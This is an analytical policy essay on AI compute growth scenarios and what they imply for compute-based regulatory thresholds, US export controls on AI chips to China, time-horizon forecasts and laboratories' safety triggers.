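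Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough to write it into law as an adjustment to the threshold. Over three years, the low estimate implies a correction of 6× and the high estimate implies 150×.

A more practical answer is to use more than one threshold. Light duties, such as notifying the regulator and reporting test results, could start at a fixed number of FLOP, while audits and outside testing could apply only to models trained with at least a tenth of the record compute. On the steady curve, with the fixed threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about 60 new models in 2030 would face the light duties and about 15 would face audits and outside testing. A regulator that can designate dangerous models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, would cover some of the remaining gap, but using this power well requires staff who test small models without being told which ones to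 look at.

### Compute that the threshold misses

A FLOP threshold measures less of what makes a model capable than it did in 2023, partly because reinforcement learning has grown. Lawyers can deal with this by defining total compute broadly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois counts the compute used for material modifications to an earlier model as well as for the original run. According to Epoch AI, European guidelines treat a modified model as a new one if the changes took more than a third of the original's training compute.

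The compute a model uses while answering also makes it more capable, but it is harder to count toward a threshold. Leaving it out may be less of a problem because the added capability costs money with each use, so only well-funded users can get much of it. That limits how many people can misuse it, though a determined government or criminal group may need it only once.

A compute threshold can miss most of a developer's models. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts them outside the definition of a frontier model in all three state laws. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, it must still publish a safety framework, but it must publish transparency reports only for the models that meet the definition.

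A test based on the developer's total compute spending would cover Anthropic regardless of the size of its individual training runs. Regulators would still have to decide which of the company's models to examine, and for that they need measurements of capability.

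## How export controls fare under each curve

Compute thresholds apply to a developer that already has the chips to train a large model. Export controls act earlier, on the supply of chips, and the United States has used them against China since October 2022. The gap in compute between the two countries may grow, hold or close, depending on each country's growth curve.

### What the US rules limit in December 2026

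The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800.

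BIS set the current limits on sales to China in January, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. BIS reviews all other applications with a presumption of denial, including those from Chinese-headquartered companies that want chips for sites abroad.

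Few chips have shipped under this policy. Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries only in August, and although US licenses allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of them had to stay outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

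Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres outside China, including chips too fast for BIS to license for sale to China. These rentals were not capped, and nobody publicly tracked their size, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May. On 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

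"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP across a data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s, which could perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, roughly a ninth of GPT-4's training compute. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

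### Turning a gap into a delay

If two countries' compute grows at the same rate, the gap between them converts directly to time:

delay in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A tenfold gap in compute is a delay of 1.4 years when both sides' compute grows 5× a year, and 2.5 years when it grows 2.5× a year. If growth slows for everyone, the same gap therefore means a longer delay.

If the growth rates differ, the gap itself changes:

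gap after t years = gap now × (leader's growth ÷ follower's growth)^t

If the leader's compute growth slows to 2.5× a year while the follower's stays at 5×, a tenfold gap halves every year and closes in 3.3 years. If the rates are reversed, the gap doubles every year and reaches 80× after three years.

The next table applies this to the four reference curves. The leader's compute follows each curve from July 2025. The follower starts with a tenth as much compute, which grows at a constant rate. The delay is how long before July 2030 the leader had the amount of compute that the follower has in July 2030.

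| Position in July 2030 | Logistic | Kinked | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, follower grows 5× a year | 0.6× | 1.25× | 10× | 110× |
| Delay, follower grows 5× a year | none | 3 months | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Gap, follower grows 2.5× a year | 19× | 40× | 320× | 3,500× |
| Delay, follower grows 2.5× a year | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 3.7 years |

If controls hold the follower to 2.5× a year, the delay is almost the same on every curve, although the gap in compute ranges from 19× to 3,500×. By 2030 the follower has only reached the level the leader passed in late 2026, when the four curves had barely separated. An official who wants to buy time therefore mainly needs a good forecast of the follower's growth, while one who wants to keep many times the rival's compute also needs a good forecast of the leader's.

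If controls fail to slow the follower, its position in 2030 depends on the leader's curve. The follower would overtake a leader on the logistic curve in early 2030, but in July 2030 it would be three months behind a leader on the kinked curve.

### A limit that stands still

BIS set its performance limit in January 2026. If the limit stays frozen and the best chips improve 1.4× a year, a buyer held to it falls 2.7× behind after three years and 5.4× after five, on top of any initial gap.

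Nvidia's B300 was already at 2.6 times the limit at the start. It performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. Epoch AI's figures imply about 35 quadrillion for the next generation, Rubin, or 6.7 times the limit. Chips improve in steps, and the step from the B300 to Rubin equals nearly three years of growth at 1.4× a year. The ratios are smaller in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats common in training, where the B300 is a little under twice the limit.

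A buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. The cap on shipments is therefore the firmer constraint. It will tighten without any action by BIS, because it depends on H200 sales to American customers, which will dwindle as those customers move to newer chips.

One large sale matters less in the long run than a change in the growth rate. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If China has a tenth of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, that shipment would raise its total by about 60%, equal to six months of growth at 2.5× a year or three and a half months at 5×. CFR warns that it would also let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres, a real drawback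 if the next year or two matter most. Actual sales were far smaller, at $2.4 billion. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is about 100,000 H200s, or 2% of China's total.

### The size of the gap now

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a gap of about 7×, according to Epoch AI. The gap between the largest sites is wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

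| Measure | US lead | Delay if both grow 5× a year | Delay if both grow 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022 | 7× | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | 14× | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's | 26× | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |

The Horinger estimate has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the gap between the two sites could be from 8× to 31×. The record site has been growing 3.3× a year, so that gap corresponds to a delay of 1.7 to 2.9 years.

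The gap will probably widen for the next year or so. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion, by then the largest American site, should have 3.7 million, or 26 times as many. Horinger's projected growth is only about 1.5× a year, and at that rate it would take six years to reach Colossus 2's present size.

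Smuggling narrows the gap somewhat. Epoch AI found that trade records from April 2024 to June 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the total is far higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Depending on the chip generation, that would power roughly one to two million H100-equivalents, or 2–4% of the world's chips. If Epoch AI's 10% figure excludes all of them, counting them shortens China's delay by two to five months at 2.5× growth.

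Electricity does not explain the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3×. Earlier published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so the new count may not be final. China's power supply is also growing quickly, and Tian and Wen think this could help it narrow the gap in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but China must first obtain them.

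### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's AI chip output. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

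These estimates for 2026 and 2028 can't be compared directly, because the first counts every source of memory and the second counts only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Counting only that domestic memory, Nvidia's lead shrinks from about 200× in 2026 to 100× in 2028, because Chinese production is rising quickly from almost nothing. Counting every source, the lead is 26× in 2026, and in 2028 it will depend on how much memory Huawei can smuggle or replace with slower types. Estimating how much compute China will have requires counting every source, while the domestic figures are the right ones for judging whether China can eventually do without foreign suppliers.

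Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's output kept growing about 2.1× a year, its estimated rate for 2026–2028, Nvidia's lead in 2030 would be 24× to 36×, down from about 100× in 2028. If both companies then kept their 2028–2030 growth rates, Huawei would catch up between 2034 and 2037. This extends two exponentials for up to nine years, so the date is a guess.

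Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because export controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The delay hardly changes, but the gap in speed grows from about 7× to 17.5× by next year as Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. Huawei presented a faster schedule in September, but Somala and Bye still thought it was unlikely to catch up (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

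### The case that controls grow stronger

Supporters argue that export controls matter more as AI needs more compute. According to CFR, China's demand for AI compute is growing exponentially, so its shortage will get worse over time. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a similar argument about training. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and CSIS cites experts who think that a frontier model could take millions by 2030.

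The argument about training assumes that the largest runs roughly follow the steady curve. On that curve, the record run of July 2028 uses 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Horinger, at its projected 2028 size and 40% utilisation, would need about 35 years to perform it. The run that the kinked curve projects for that date would still take Horinger 17 years.

The training runs of 2026 suggest a different answer. At its current size, Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is half of Grok 4's total and more than Anthropic used for most of this year's models. If the largest runs stay near their present size, a chip shortage can't stop a Chinese company from matching them, though it can force the company to give up a lot of other work.

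These calculations assume Chinese and American chips differ only in speed, which makes the Chinese ones look better than they are. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI attributes this to unstable, poorly documented software.

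CFR's argument about demand depends less on the size of single training runs. A country can be short of compute because its people want to use AI, whether or not its largest models grow. But growing demand also raises Chinese chipmakers' prices and profits, which gives them money to expand.

### The case that controls buy a fixed delay

Critics think that controls delay China by a few years at most and help to build a rival chip industry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Huang had a commercial interest, but the Commerce Department made a related argument for the January rule. In BIS's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

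Export controls could most plausibly speed up Chinese chipmaking through software. Nvidia's programming tools improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in them. Epoch AI thinks controls could give Huawei similar feedback by pushing Chinese laboratories onto its chips. But Epoch AI also says this process has barely begun, and that laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

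Extra demand does less to increase the number of chips. Huawei has already put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei can't increase output to serve more customers until it gets more memory.

A long-run response to export controls would show up in memory factories. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will go from using 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. That is growth of 2.7× a year over the three years, but only 1.8× a year over the last two. China could keep pace with growth of 2.5× a year elsewhere at the first rate but not the second. Improving yields would add to either rate.

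Nobody can say how much of this investment the controls caused. Beijing limited H200 imports even after Washington had allowed them, which suggests that relaxing the controls now would not undo the investment. The Chinese government now seems determined to continue domestic production.

The fixed-delay view requires American laboratories' compute growth to slow while China's does not. American growth probably will slow once those laboratories hold most of the world's chips. But little evidence suggests that China can keep its pace before 2028, because it will still be making very few chips with its own memory. After that, its growth depends on memory factories that are still under construction. I expect China's delay in total compute to lengthen until about 2028, and I would not trust any forecast of it beyond 2030.

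### Models lag less than chips

China trails the United States by much less in model capabilities than in compute. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, put the American lead in models at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had forecast that China would match American model capabilities in 2025, while the United States kept a large lead in total compute.

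Parekh attributes the closeness to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because of the first two, China's recorded share of chips understates what its developers could use. Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. In November, the US government and American labs acted against all three. If the lead grows well beyond nine months in 2027, that would be good evidence that these practices had been keeping it short.

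### Why running models counts too

Discussion of export controls used to focus mainly on their effect on training. The November rule covers computing power for "training or running" advanced models, because a government could use many copies of a finished model for cyberattacks or weapons research. RAND likewise expects total compute to matter more than a lead on benchmarks, because total compute determines how widely a country can use AI.

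A lead in chips affects running models differently from training them. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run. If the chips stay divided as they are now, China's tenth could run about 190 million agents on V4 Pro, while the American share could run at most 43 million on Fable 5, the stronger model. If American companies ran V4 Pro too, they would have seven times as many agents as China. The chip gap therefore leads to a matching gap in the number of agents only when both sides use equally efficient models.

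Memory bandwidth also matters more here, because a model rereads its parameters from memory as it writes each piece of its answer. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese-made memory rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 0.5% and 1% measured by arithmetic speed. Nvidia's lead in bandwidth is still about 32× in 2028.

The November rule may restrict running models less than training them. A training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas requests from different users can go to different sites, each under the 12 million TPP limit. SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The limit will also become stricter over time if BIS doesn't change it. If rents fall as fast as chip performance per dollar rises, a customer who rents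 half the permitted amount today will reach the limit in about 21 months at the same spending.

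## Timelines and the safety plans built on them

Planners can estimate when AI will reach a dangerous capability by converting a compute curve into a growth curve for METR's time horizon. A two-year delay helps a government or laboratory only if the safety work it needs takes less than two years.

### From compute growth to a doubling time

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to that pace if compute growth slowed. Their model starts with an unspecified function F, which turns effective compute (training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A) into a time horizon Y:

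Y = F(A × C)

The multiplier grows through research, and the only input to research in the model is the compute spent on experiments, E:

yearly rise in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows by a steady factor each year, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. Compute is growing so fast that A's growth rate settles within months.

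If developers also split their compute between training and experiments in a constant ratio, the two formulas combine:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

The growth rates are again natural logarithms, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, and take a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same, and better algorithms would account for nearly half of the horizon's total growth.

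The horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, its logarithm falls from 1.61 to 0.92, which is 57% of the old rate. A seven-month doubling time for the horizon then becomes 7 ÷ 0.57, or about 12 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families whose members differ mainly in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Comparing models from different years would have mixed the effect of compute with that of better algorithms. The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

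If γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for each family's different level on each benchmark. The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, which was too little for the largest. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, a single slope explained 95% of the variation.

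They don't consider this decisive, since it rests on two families and a curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, at 97%. The test also covers only the step from compute to horizon, so it can't show whether experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, which is the most disputed assumption.

### How far the dates move

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which roughly follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success it arrives seven years later than it would on the historical trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is always shorter, so it has more doublings left when the slowdown begins. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays, and a one-week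 horizon at 50% success would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The same method gives dates for the four reference curves if each one describes a developer's total research compute. The calculation below starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). It assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows 5× a year, and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

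| Horizon at 50% success | Logistic | Kinked | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2028 | December 2028 | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| One year | never | August 2032 | May 2030 | July 2029 |

The curves reach the one-month horizon within a year of each other, but they differ widely on the one-year horizon. The logistic curve never reaches it, because it levels off at about 300 hours.

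For the nearer milestone, measurement error matters more than the compute curve. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about two years at the old pace. The interval is this wide because METR's test suite contains few very long tasks.

Time horizons depend even more on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two to three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or two and a half years at seven months per doubling. A plan that gives a date for "one-month tasks" therefore needs to specify the kind of task.

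### A faster trend or an accelerating one

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. At that pace, the one-month horizon would arrive in June 2027, ten months earlier than on the steady curve in the table. The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, because METR has no measured horizon for several newer models and reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

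Some forecasters think the horizon grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. They reason that people who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so beyond some length, longer tasks may not require new skills. An AI that could handle tasks of that length would have no finite horizon.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from seven months, the one-month horizon arrives only three or four months earlier than on a plain exponential, but the one-year horizon arrives 14 months earlier. Infinitely many doublings would take 7 ÷ 0.1, or 70 months, which puts an infinite horizon in December 2031. If the first doubling takes 129 days instead, the infinite horizon comes in August 2029.

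This is the same problem as with the hyperbolic curve. The date when the projected horizon becomes infinite depends on the current doubling time and the assumed 10%, but not on the current horizon. With the same doubling time, a model that could only manage one-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as Opus 4.6. The data also barely constrain the 10%.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) became part of the dispute because the forecasts behind its scenario gave weight to a superexponential curve. The team has since explained that 2027 was its most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that its members' median dates were somewhat later. By August 2026 some of them had grown dissatisfied with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted that people disagree strongly about how superexponential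 the trend is, and that the answer can change a forecast enormously. They also couldn't say what horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They added two other indicators, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves predict METR's horizons and three other measures. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date and scored its predictions for the next six months. The curves included a straight line, a double exponential and a hyperbola on a logarithmic scale. Across the horizons and two of the other measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

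For time horizons, that pair of lines is a kinked exponential with a jump. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that setting.

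In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the break in METR's time horizons to October 2024, when growth sped up by 40%. A steady compute curve implies a constant doubling time, so it would not have predicted the break. Developers had found a better way to use compute, and a compute forecast cannot predict when such a break will happen or how large it will be.

### Faster progress without faster training compute

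The model by Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, provides evidence on that point. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for the report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

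If the pace of progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, the constant linking the two has roughly doubled in a year. Earlier in 2026, Todd raised the possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump in benchmark results came from an unusually large, unsustainable rise in training compute. METR's finding counts against that explanation, at least for Anthropic.

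The estimate is still fragile. It comes mainly from Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old trend. The case for a lasting change depends on unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

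METR ruled out training compute, but a laboratory also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Applying 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

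On this view, the compute curve still matters, as long as it measures all research compute and not just the largest training run. Anthropic had the money to expand. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and now spends nearly $40 billion a year. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

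Whitfill and colleagues also give a version of their model in which research needs people as well as chips. They conclude that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6× a year. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, effective research labour would have to grow 6.7× a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. With staff growing 1.6×, AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by about 4 every year.

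Nobody has shown a fourfold gain every year. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and METR's Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. A doubling over two years or more is well short of fourfold a year, though the yearly gain may be rising.

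Whether AI could speed up AI progress without more chips depends partly on how algorithms scale. If a technique that helps a small model usually helps a large one, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If the best algorithm depends on scale, each promising idea needs a test near the size of a frontier run, and the supply of chips limits how many tests a laboratory can do. A simple model by Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, predicts superintelligence within about a year if software alone can drive the feedback loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

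Feedback from AI capability to AI research can make capability accelerate sharply while compute grows at a steady exponential rate. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), compute doubles every six months throughout, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Even so, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its scale and about 3 months to cover the second, because more capable models do better research.

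### Forecasts that moved within the year

The METR report changed published timelines within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Their model, less than three months old, had put the probability of that much speedup by November below 4%, even with the most aggressive forecaster's settings. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

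They reached that view by extending several different trends.

| What they extended | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7× | February 2027 |
| AI's judgement about which experiments to run, as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup in software research per point of benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
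| Researchers' reported productivity gains, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months, although all the methods start from nearly the same evidence. The full model gives the earliest date partly because, unlike the simple extrapolations, it lets automation speed up later progress. Its dates moved later when the group required it to match a smaller speedup, 1.2-fold, in May 2026. The rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is based on two uncertain values.

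These forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (later revised to 75%). Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold progress back further. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he still gave even odds that a superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, but by November he expected one in 2027.

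### Plans that rest on a date

Suppose a laboratory starts a three-year research programme in December 2026 to make sure it can supervise AI systems that carry out one-year tasks alone. The programme ends in December 2029. On the kinked curve, that is two years and eight months before such systems arrive, and on the steady curve it is five months before. On the accelerating curve, the programme ends five months after they arrive, and if horizons keep doubling every 129 days, about 15 months after.

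A laboratory that relied on the slower curves could also misjudge its budget. A manager who believed the kinked curve might reasonably spread the same work over five years, and would then miss the deadline on three of the four trends above. Finishing late would leave the capability unsupervised, which is worse than wasting some money by finishing early. For work that takes years, planning for an early date therefore makes sense even if a later one is more likely.

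A date is still useful for decisions that can't wait for a measurement, such as hiring, funding and building secure data centres. But a plan should record which curve produced the date, so that someone can revise the date when the curve fails. The forecasts above moved by a year or more between August and November 2026, which is a third of the programme's length.

### Tests at multiples of effective compute

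Company frameworks tried to avoid dates by tying safety tests to effective compute. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise, and at least every three months. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a sixfold rise. A company can apply a compute threshold without forecasting compute growth, because the threshold triggers tests less often if growth slows.

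The rule needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure than compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5× a year, with an interval from 1.9× to 37×. If training compute grows 5× a year, a fourfold rise in effective compute takes 5.8 months at the central estimate, and between 3 and 7 months across the interval. If compute growth falls to 2.5× a year, the same rise takes 7.7 months at the central estimate.

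The events of 2026 show a more serious weakness. The largest known training run has not grown since July 2025, so effective compute per run would have grown only as fast as algorithms improved. At 3.5× a year, a fourfold rise takes 13 months. If METR is right, tests would have become rarer in the year when Anthropic's models improved twice as fast. A company could correct this by raising its estimate of algorithmic progress, but it would have to measure capability anyway to do so.

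### Triggers based on measured capability

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold of that kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. The first is that capabilities are progressing, or the company expects them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

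This trigger needs no forecast of compute, but the company has to decide whether it has been met, which has proved difficult. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the report added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the report, thinks it already has.

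Compute also matters to the condition about causes. If Tadepalli is right that more than half of the acceleration came from other inputs, chiefly research compute, Anthropic could argue that it has not met the threshold even though its models are improving twice as fast. A rule meant to detect dangerous acceleration would then depend on an accounting of research compute that outsiders can't see.

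The evidence for such judgements can be thin. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and, on the report's evidence alone, would probably have rejected the company's low estimate of the risk from automated research. METR accepted the estimate because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key part of research. It advised Anthropic to survey more staff and ask them more precise questions about how they use AI.

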